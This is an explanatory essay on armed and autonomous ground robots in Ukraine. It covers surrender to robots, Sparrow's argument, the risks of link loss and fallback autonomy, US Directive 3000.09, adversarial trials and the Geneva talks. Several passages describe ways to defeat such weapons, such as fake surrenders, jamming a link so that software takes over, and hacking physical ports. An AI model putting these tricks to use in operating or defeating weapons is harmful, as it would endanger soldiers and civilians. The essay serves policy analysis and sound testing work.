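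A more famous video shows three Russians surrendering to a TW-7.62. DevDroid reported the capture on 27 January 2026. The men come out of a building with their arms raised, then lie down. One is apparently covered in blood. Tangermann notes that another drone seems to be watching them. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* calls the robot autonomous, while Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, calls it remotely operated. Litnarovych's description fits the other evidence about DevDroid's machines better.

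The company said the capture involved "no risk for our fighters". Its director of research and development, Oleg Fedoryshyn, was more careful in the Business Insider article *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender* (2026). He said that units don't tell manufacturers everything about their operations and that he suspected Ukrainian soldiers were nearby.

To surrender to a robot, a soldier has to make a signal that someone can see through a camera. Raised arms and a cardboard sign were clear enough in these cases. In 2022, Ukraine published a video explaining how to surrender to aerial drones. But the soldier may not know that he is facing a machine. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), a Ukrainian officer says that some Russians gave up simply because they heard a machine gun nearby. Such soldiers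 might shout, expecting a gunner to hear them, or wave a white cloth at a trench instead of at the robot.

Other soldiers get no chance to signal surrender. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillya. Three aerial drones and two robots with machine guns attacked and killed them. According to Noone, the soldiers never heard the robots.

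If the soldier does signal that he is surrendering, the operator has to recognise the signal, stop firing and tell everyone else who is attacking the same men. In Kharkiv, that meant the pilots of the aerial drones and the operators of the other exploding robots. A drone pilot who doesn't hear in time could still kill the men after the robot operator has seen their cardboard sign.

After that, the robot can do little more than keep its gun on the men or follow them while an aerial drone leads the way. It can't search them, tie their hands or bandage the one who is bleeding. Until soldiers take charge, the men remain prisoners only as long as they believe the robot would shoot if they ran.

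### What a false surrender costs

Fedoryshyn thinks robots are well suited to taking prisoners. A soldier who pretends to surrender may attack the people who come to collect him or set off a grenade, which Ukraine says has happened. If a robot comes instead, the worst he can do is "destroy some metal, and that's all".

Suppose that one surrender in ten is false and that each false one destroys a $29,000 robot. The average loss is then $2,900 per surrender. If soldiers collected the prisoners instead, one surrender in ten could get somebody killed, and frightened soldiers might shoot men with their hands up to avoid that risk. An operator in a shelter doesn't face that risk, so he doesn't have to shoot. This supports Arkin's view that an expendable robot can give people the benefit of the doubt.

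Somebody still has to search the prisoners. A man who hides a grenade from the robot's camera can use it against the soldiers at the end of his walk. The operator could first make him take off his coat and body armour in front of the camera, if the prisoner understands the order and isn't too badly hurt to obey it.

Men who pretend to surrender can also distract the operator, as they could on the Korean border, or get past the robot. They could lie down whenever the gun turns towards them, wait until the robot leaves to have its battery changed, and then pick up their rifles and walk on. They might also take the machine gun. The ban on perfidy may not cover this if they don't harm or capture anyone.

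### Sparrow's argument

In the cases from Ukraine, a human operator could judge whether the men meant to surrender. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks whether an autonomous weapon could do this without an operator. He assumes for the sake of argument that such weapons can already tell military objects from civilian ones in some settings. He argues that recognising a surrender is harder because the software has to identify what people are doing as well as what they are. It must detect that soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands.

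The signals also differ between countries and between kinds of military unit, so the software has to work out what people intend. According to Sparrow, a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's power. He also intends the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent. A soldier who puts down his rifle to tie his boot looks much the same for a moment, but intends none of this. The cardboard sign in Kharkiv made these intentions clear only to someone who could read it.

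Even if the weapon recognises the signal, the surrender may be false. Sparrow points out that troops could "spoof" a weapon that accepted every surrender by surrendering whenever it was about to attack them and fighting again once it had moved away. The weapon might recognise the trick once they opened fire, but the next time they raised their hands, it would have to judge whether they meant it.

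He also describes a case in which soldiers surrender in good faith to a robot that can't take them prisoner, and no human unit arrives. After a reasonable time, he says, they would be within their rights to rejoin the fighting. But if their enemies then came to see every surrender to a robot as false, that would be disastrous for soldiers who really wanted to give up. NC13 avoided this in Kharkiv by having drones lead the prisoners to its own lines, which works only if those lines are within walking distance.

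One remedy Sparrow considers is for troops to carry radio beacons that signal their surrender to robots, but insurgents are unlikely to have them, and a soldier who lost his could not surrender to a robot. Armies could also limit autonomous weapons to fighting in which surrender is easy to recognise or rarely arises. A tank crew, for example, usually surrenders by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out. He thinks this limit is the most promising remedy, but surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry in towns and jungle. Ukraine's gun robots mostly fight infantry, so the limit would rule out much of what an autonomous version could do.

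Requiring an operator to approve every attack would help most with surrender. Sparrow objects that the weapon could then no longer work without a link to its operator or act faster than a person, which are two of its main advantages. Ukraine currently accepts these limits.

When no human approves each attack, Sparrow thinks much depends on how long the weapon operates alone. Some torpedoes run for up to forty minutes. If a ship surrenders in that time and the torpedo sinks it anyway, he calls that a tragedy but not a war crime, because the captain who fired had checked the target. He describes such a weapon as being on a "tight leash". A weapon on a "long leash" searches for targets for days or months, and no human has checked whether the particular people it attacks have surrendered. Sparrow says he can't decide whether this is ever acceptable. A TW 12.7 that chose its own targets at a crossroads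 for two days would be on a long leash.

Before Sparrow's article appeared, Ronald Arkin, Michael Schmitt and the military ethicist Stephen Coleman had all taken positions that conflict with its argument. Arkin wanted to judge robots against how soldiers actually perform. By that standard, if soldiers fail to recognise two surrenders in twenty, a robot that fails to recognise one is an improvement. Sparrow replies that people already expect soldiers to do better than they do, by making every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered. He also thinks robots should arguably be nearly perfect, since there is no obvious limit to how good a machine's recognition could become.

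Schmitt held the person who launches the weapon responsible for what it does. Sparrow says that, on this view, letting the weapon operate with little supervision might be acceptable if the risk of attacking people who had surrendered was small enough. But he questions whether a calculation made before launch is enough if the commander owes a duty to each person the weapon might kill. Arkin's standard would save more lives if the robot does perform better than human soldiers, but that would be hard to prove when people are trying to fool it.

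Coleman suggested that troops can surrender only to a unit that can take control of them. If he is right, nobody can surrender to a robot on its own, so there is no surrender for it to recognise. Sparrow answers that this would make matters worse, because the army would be using a weapon that gives its enemies no way to surrender, and the law forbids orders to leave no survivors. The captures in Ukraine suggest a practical way round Coleman's objection, in which the robot accepts the surrender and people elsewhere take the prisoners.

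Sparrow expected robots to have difficulty recognising surrender for perhaps several decades. He was probably too pessimistic about perception, since detecting raised arms is now a fairly ordinary computer vision task. His point about intention has held up better, because a man pretending to surrender raises his arms the same way as one who means it.

### What a remote operator can see

A remote operator can judge intentions better than software, and unlike a soldier on the spot, he can take his time without risking his life. But he can only judge from what his equipment shows him. Defence24 notes that a ground robot's camera sits low, so tall grass or a heap of rubble can hide a man's hands. The Reuters journalists saw a black-and-white picture, in which blood or a uniform's colours would be hard to make out. An aerial drone can show who is behind the rubble, but it can't show a pistol under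 a coat, and fog or enemy fire can make it unusable when the operator needs it. Even with a perfect picture, he would still have to decide what to do if an unarmed man reached the twenty-metre line and kept walking towards the robot.

None of the accounts of the 45 days, the surrenders or the 28-robot attack describes a civilian meeting an armed robot. Civilians do meet unarmed robots, which have delivered supplies to them as well as to soldiers, according to Noone's article. Reuters also describes robots carrying rations to besieged cities in Donetsk.

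This could become dangerous because most of these machines have the same basic shape, which Noone compares to a flatbed trolley on tracks. Someone who has received food from one robot may walk up to another without noticing that it carries a gun. An operator who knows this has a good reason to hold fire, and a Russian infiltrator in ordinary clothes could exploit that by carrying an empty water can to look like a civilian who needs water.

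### Losing the link

The operator can help only while connected to the robot. Enemy jamming, hills and bad weather can interrupt a radio link. Trees and terrain make this problem worse for ground robots than for aerial drones. RAND points out that a fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but the cable limits the robot's range, and an explosion or rough ground can cut it. 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* (2026) adds that cables snag on trees.

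Many Ukrainian robots use the satellite internet service Starlink, which is harder to jam because it switches quickly between frequencies. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink is "not impervious" to jamming. Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block it, because Ukrainian drones have repeatedly destroyed Russia's truck-sized jammers. The company that runs Starlink can also cut off users, as it did in February 2026 when it blocked Russian military use of its terminals. Ukraine still has access, but its robot operators depend on the same company's decisions.

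Ukraine is trying to fit each robot with several links. If a robot has three links that fail independently and are each down 20 percent of the time, all three are down together 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³), or about 23 minutes in a two-day shift. But an enemy will try to make them fail together. He can jam the radio and satellite links at the same time, cut the cable with a mortar, and send his men across while all three are down.

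Russian troops seem to have had more success destroying robots than seizing them. There are no hacked or stolen robots in the accounts of the 45 days, the surrenders and the 28-robot attack. Drones make soldiers on both sides reluctant to walk into the open, which gives a robot some protection from thieves that SWORDS would have lacked. But Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last only about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy finds and destroys them. If a gun robot's battery dies, its machine gun stays in the field until somebody fetches it.

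According to Fortune's *Ukraine recruits robot dogs to replace soldiers on its front line* (2024), the operator of one unarmed robot dog can use an emergency switch to erase its data if the Russians capture it. If the erase command travels over the robot's ordinary control link, captors who jam that link before the command is sent can keep both the robot and its data.

### Stop, return or continue

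An armed robot needs a preset response for when its operator's commands stop arriving. The simplest is to stop and lock the gun. Then the robot can't shoot anyone by mistake, but an enemy with a jammer can walk past it or take the gun. It may also lose its prisoners. If the three men in the January video had noticed that the robot no longer moved its gun, they could have got up and left. When the picture came back, the operator would have had to decide whether the men walking away were escaping or looking for someone who could accept their surrender.

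The robot could instead lock its gun and drive back by itself. This keeps the gun from the enemy, but it needs software that can drive across a battlefield. RAND considers that at least as hard as driving a taxi through London, and Noone says that even the latest machine vision has trouble with the churned-up ground between the lines. The robot could retrace its route if no new crater or mine lay in the way. It would also have to avoid running over people lying in front of it to surrender. With this design, an enemy could use a jammer to send the robot away from its post at will, and could watch where it went to find the crew that services it.

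If the robot keeps fighting after losing its link, jamming no longer opens a gap in the line. Tollast expects Ukraine to work hard on full autonomy and probably to achieve it on a large scale. But software would then decide whom to shoot whenever the link was down.

Let *a* be the share of protected people whom the operator wrongly shoots, *b* the same share for the software, and *q* the share of the time that the link is down. On average the robot wrongly shoots a share

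(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*.

Suppose that *a* is 1 percent, *b* is 10 percent and the link is down 5 percent of the time. The average is then 1.45 percent, which doesn't look much worse than the operator alone. But that average holds only if the link fails at random. An enemy with a jammer can choose when the software takes over, and the figure is then 10 percent. If he knows a trick that fools the software but not a person, he can jam the link and then use the trick.

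An enemy commander who can jam the robot's link to its operator could even turn it on his own troops as they surrender. Ukraine alleges that some Russian commanders tell their troops not to surrender. Such a commander could wait until his men came out with their hands up and then jam the link. Even though the operator had accepted their surrender, software that can't recognise one might shoot them, which would deter other soldiers who saw it from surrendering.

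A more cautious version would let the robot finish only an attack that the operator had approved before the link failed. The operator's judgement would still be good for a second or two, much as it is for Sparrow's torpedo, but after ten seconds the target might have dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

Software that only drives the robot can't shoot anyone, so an army could automate the journey home long before it automates the gun. The army would still need soldiers close enough to guard the crossroads while the robot was away and to collect anyone who had surrendered there.

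## The American test for weapons that face adaptive enemies

An army that lets a robot choose its own targets when the radio link fails must first decide whether the software is good enough. The United States has published its standard in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version sets out what developers must show before American forces may use such a weapon, and its requirements account for an enemy who is trying to make the weapon fail.

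### What the directive requires

The design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when the weapon uses force, but a human does not have to approve each shot.

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Walking up to a robot unarmed is one of the most practicable countermeasures, but the directive never mentions unarmed approaches, fake surrenders or crowds. A test team that thinks of countermeasures as jammers and decoys could leave them out.

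The weapon must also complete each attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get instructions from the operator. A robot that has lost its link to the operator can't get instructions, so it would have to break off.

The directive requires protection against tampering and hacking to match the harm that could follow if the weapon attacked the wrong target or an outsider interfered with it. The armed services must test the weapon's cyber defences repeatedly. Any AI in the weapon must also withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing", so the directive covers deception as well as intrusion.

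Its list of possible causes of failure is just as broad. It includes accidents, such as human error, coding mistakes and broken parts, and enemy actions, such as cyber-attacks, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing and decoys. The list ends with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A developer whose robot shot the wrong person therefore couldn't excuse the failure by showing that the enemy had fooled the sensors.

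The directive is less clear about a robot that holds fire, as ordered, on an unarmed man who then tips it over. Losing the robot to enemy action fits the definition of a failure. But if the weapon still meets its mission's objectives, the duty to minimise failures covers only unintended engagements. A robot sent to watch a farm track for a night may have met its objectives even if it lost its machine gun at dawn.

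The directive gives no figures for how rare unintended engagements must be, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A commander could learn little about a gun beside a village from a threshold for a missile that attacks ships.

### Who has to approve the weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon at each of two stages, before formal development begins and before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

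At the first review, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that there are plans to test the weapon against possible enemy actions. At the second, they check that the tests have taken place, that the security measures are built in and working, and that operators can understand the weapon. Engineers must also have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers review the weapon both times.

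A modified weapon needs new approval if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the earlier review. This rule doesn't apply if the enemy changes tactics but the army doesn't change the robot. The department then relies on a separate duty to monitor weapons in service and retest them when conditions change.

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

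- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that attack objects, such as incoming rockets, to protect a staffed base or a crewed vehicle from a sudden or massed attack;
- supervised autonomous weapons that attack objects to protect uncrewed vehicles;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a microwave beam that stalls an engine.

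SWORDS and most of Ukraine's gun robots would have skipped the review under the first exemption, but they would still have had to pass the tests. A supervised sentry gun that picks out people by itself would need the review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only objects. Canning's robot, which shoots at rifles, is harder to classify. If it were guarding itself under an operator's supervision, a lawyer might argue that the third exemption applies, but the argument would be strained when the person holding the rifle was likely to die.

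The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Commanders will most often claim such a need in wartime, when the enemy is also looking hardest for weaknesses.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review, and that an official at a January 2023 briefing refused to discuss individual weapons. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) saw the new text, which forbids no type of autonomous weapon outright, as a clearer route to approval.

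### The update ordered in 2026

The January 2023 version of the directive was still in force in March 2026, according to a briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the latest confirmed version.

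The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the military's use of AI. But it also calls for robust AI, which it defines as AI that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive applied that definition strictly, a developer couldn't dismiss the case of the marines in the cardboard box by saying the robot was built to detect people walking.

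US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order, concerned that a quick rewrite might shorten testing, rush weapons into service or leave commanders and operators less able to use their own judgement. Other policy has moved towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV, quotes a targeting manual revised in April, which states that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". An official responded that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

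The department may also lack the staff to apply its standard. The directive leaves the definition of "robust AI" to a separate plan for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts.

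The auditors also surveyed officials working on ten AI weapons and tools. Three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This suggests that the department could be slow to notice a new trick. It doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, because some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

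### Why 300 trials without a failure prove little

Suppose that a test team sends 300 people towards a robot, one at a time, and it treats all of them correctly. If the robot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still give such a clean record at least 5 percent of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1 percent.

Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so the team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

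Even the 1 percent figure holds only if later visitors resemble those in the trials. If all 300 walked up in daylight, the result doesn't cover someone who crawls up at night. The figure also combines two kinds of failure. To measure them separately, the team might send 150 people whom the robot must not shoot and 150 whom it should stop. Because each group is half as large, the bound for each failure rate rises to about 2 percent.

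Random trials are also likely to miss a rare weakness, such as the one the fighter with the blanket exploited. If one behaviour in 1,000 defeats the robot, the chance that 300 random trials never include it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. The team would probably report a perfect score, but an enemy who found that behaviour could use it every time.

Running more random trials helps only slowly. The team would need about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that behaviour. If the robot had ten weaknesses, each as rare as that one, 300 trials would reveal between two and three of them on average. Engineers could fix those, but seven or eight would remain, any of which an enemy could exploit.

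The enemy can also search for longer than the test team. Suppose he has someone try one odd behaviour a day in front of each of 20 identical robots. If he chose the behaviours at random and one attempt in 1,000 worked, he would take about 50 days on average to find a trick. In practice he would be quicker, because he can see which attempts nearly worked and vary them.

### A trial with people who want the robot to fail

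A better test would pay people to beat the robot. Some of them should have had no part in designing it, since designers tend to try the approaches they have already planned for. The army would replace the gun with a camera that records where each shot would have gone. It would give the testers several weeks and let them watch how the robot reacts, as fighters near a real post could. One group might also get the robot's written rules, to show how much keeping them secret protects the robot.

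The testers would have no visible weapons and could do anything short of injuring someone. They might crowd round the robot, pretend to be hurt, surrender and then run, or bring it tea. They would score a point for getting past it, touching it or removing its gun. They would also score for tricking it into "shooting" someone harmless, because an enemy may want that more than the gun.

Other people would have to pass by on ordinary errands, or the operator would soon assume that every visitor was a tester. Some should be hard of hearing or speak another language, and some should play soldiers who really want to surrender. The organisers would know each person's role, but the operator and the engineers would not. Nobody could reasonably send small children up to a machine that aims at them, even an unarmed one, so the trial would provide little evidence of how the robot would treat a child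 like the scout who found Scharre's team.

A separate team would try to hack the robot. Its members would first take apart a robot and a control unit, as an enemy who captured them might, and then attack a second robot by radio or through its physical ports. The teams should work separately at first so that it is clear which weakness let them in. Later they should work together, because an enemy can jam the link and then send someone who knows how to fool the software.

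Testers who know that the gun is a camera will take risks that a fighter might not, as Soni and Fox's volunteers did when they knew about the safety switch. The trial therefore can't predict how many people would dare to approach, but it can show what would happen if they did.

An average success rate would hide the most useful results. Suppose the testers invent ten tricks and try each 20 times. Nine of them work once each and the tenth works 14 times. The average success rate is 11.5 percent (23 out of 200), but an enemy who hears about the tenth trick has a 70 percent chance of success. The army should judge the robot by that trick until engineers have fixed the weakness, and then have the testers look for the next one.

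A trial like this can't produce a neat upper bound, because nobody knows how many tricks remain. Two teams working independently could provide a rough estimate. If one team finds eight tricks, the other finds six, and four are the same, the first team has found two-thirds of the second team's tricks. If it has also found two-thirds of all the tricks, there are about 12. The teams have found ten between them, so perhaps two remain. The true number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to find the easy tricks first.

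### From the results to limits on use

The army would count wrongful engagements and failures to engage separately, then use both counts to decide where the robot may go and what it may do there. The findings in this table are invented.

| What the trial finds | Limit on use |
|---|---|
| The fastest tester removes the gun in three minutes | Post the robot only where soldiers can reach it in two |
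| The software shoots people who surrender lying down | An operator must approve every shot |
| A crowd of ten can always block the camera | Don't use the robot alone in a town |
| Intruders get in through a socket on the body | Keep the robot out of service until engineers close it |

Some robots would end up with so many limits that soldiers would rather do without them. That would also be a useful result, and discovering it in a trial would do much less harm than discovering it after the robots were deployed among civilians.

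The limits hold only for the software that was tested. The directive requires "appropriate" further testing of changes made after the first operational tests, using simulations wherever feasible, to check that the changes haven't weakened important safety features. Simulations can quickly replay known tricks, but they won't reveal new ones, and Zhu and colleagues' clothing tests showed that they can't be relied on to reproduce a real approach.

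Retesting also conflicts with the directive's requirement for quick reprogramming. If engineers can correct a fault in a day but a new trial takes three weeks, a commander must either keep using the faulty software or switch to a version that nobody has tried to defeat. Engineers can install the correction at once, test it against every known trick, and let the robot fire only with an operator's approval until the full trial is over. They can also keep the software that controls firing separate and small so that it rarely changes.

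Earlier tests have covered parts of this trial. The marines in the Squad X game invented their own ways to reach the robot, but accounts of the game mention neither a gun nor any civilians. The soldiers who hunted MAARS at Fort Benning faced an armed robot whose operators could shoot them on sight. Laflamme and others broke into robots that had no weapons. It is unclear whether any army has combined unarmed approaches, intrusion and both kinds of failure in one test.

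An army that had tested its robot this way might well keep quiet, because a list of the tricks that worked would show its enemies how to exploit the robot. It could still publish how long the testers had, how many tricks they found and what limits it set as a result. Unless it publishes at least that much, people who live near the robot have to take the army's word that it is safe.

### The talks in Geneva

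The directive binds only American forces. Governments have tried for more than a decade to agree on international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In 2021 the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used against people, as Article 36 had proposed a year earlier, and any whose effects users can't adequately understand or predict. It wanted to keep other autonomous weapons legal but limit their targets, their duration and area of operation, and the situations in which armies use them, for example by keeping them away from civilians. A human would have to supervise them and be able to step in.

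Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

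Delegates agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding. In CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might view it less favourably. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference said the mandate would help separate weapons that states should ban from those they could allow under regulation. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so armies must apply the general law of war to them.

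### A ban or regulation by testing

The main argument for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people is that trials can reveal tricks but can't show that none remain. People can also change how they look and behave far more easily than a ship or a rocket can. A ban would avoid relying on the judgement of the army that wants the weapon, which also runs the tests, decides what failure rate is acceptable and can waive its own review.

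It would also take away some of the enemy's options. An enemy who jammed a robot's link could no longer cause software to take over the choice of human targets. A trick that fools a classifier would make the gun fire only if it also fooled an operator.

Supporters of testing answer that a ban would also rule out a weapon that shot fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. If a robot had done so in an honest trial, with the same testers trying to trick both it and the soldiers, banning it could lead to more deaths. The countries most likely to build such weapons may also refuse to sign a ban, whereas any of them can improve its testing on its own. *Additional Protocol I* already requires its members to check whether a new weapon would break international law, but each state checks its own weapons and need not publish the results.

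A ban would also be hard to police. DODAAM sells the Super aEgis II with some modes that require human approval and some that don't, so an inspector who saw the gun in its safest mode couldn't be sure it would stay that way. Regulation by testing has much the same weakness, because an army can change the software the day after the trial.

The case for a ban is stronger where a robot would choose targets among people in the open, because a comparison with soldiers has to include an enemy who studies the robot for months, and no trial lasts that long. Testing is more convincing for weapons that attack only objects, such as a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, because such a gun can't mistake a person for a rocket. People below can still be hurt when it hits a rocket, so even these weapons need limits on where armies use them.

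Neither the Red Cross nor Article 36 proposed banning robots whose operators choose each human target. Such robots already fight in Ukraine, and their operators also have to deal with unarmed strangers. So even if autonomous weapons were banned, the owners of these robots would have the same reasons to test them by hiring people to walk up and try to take the gun.
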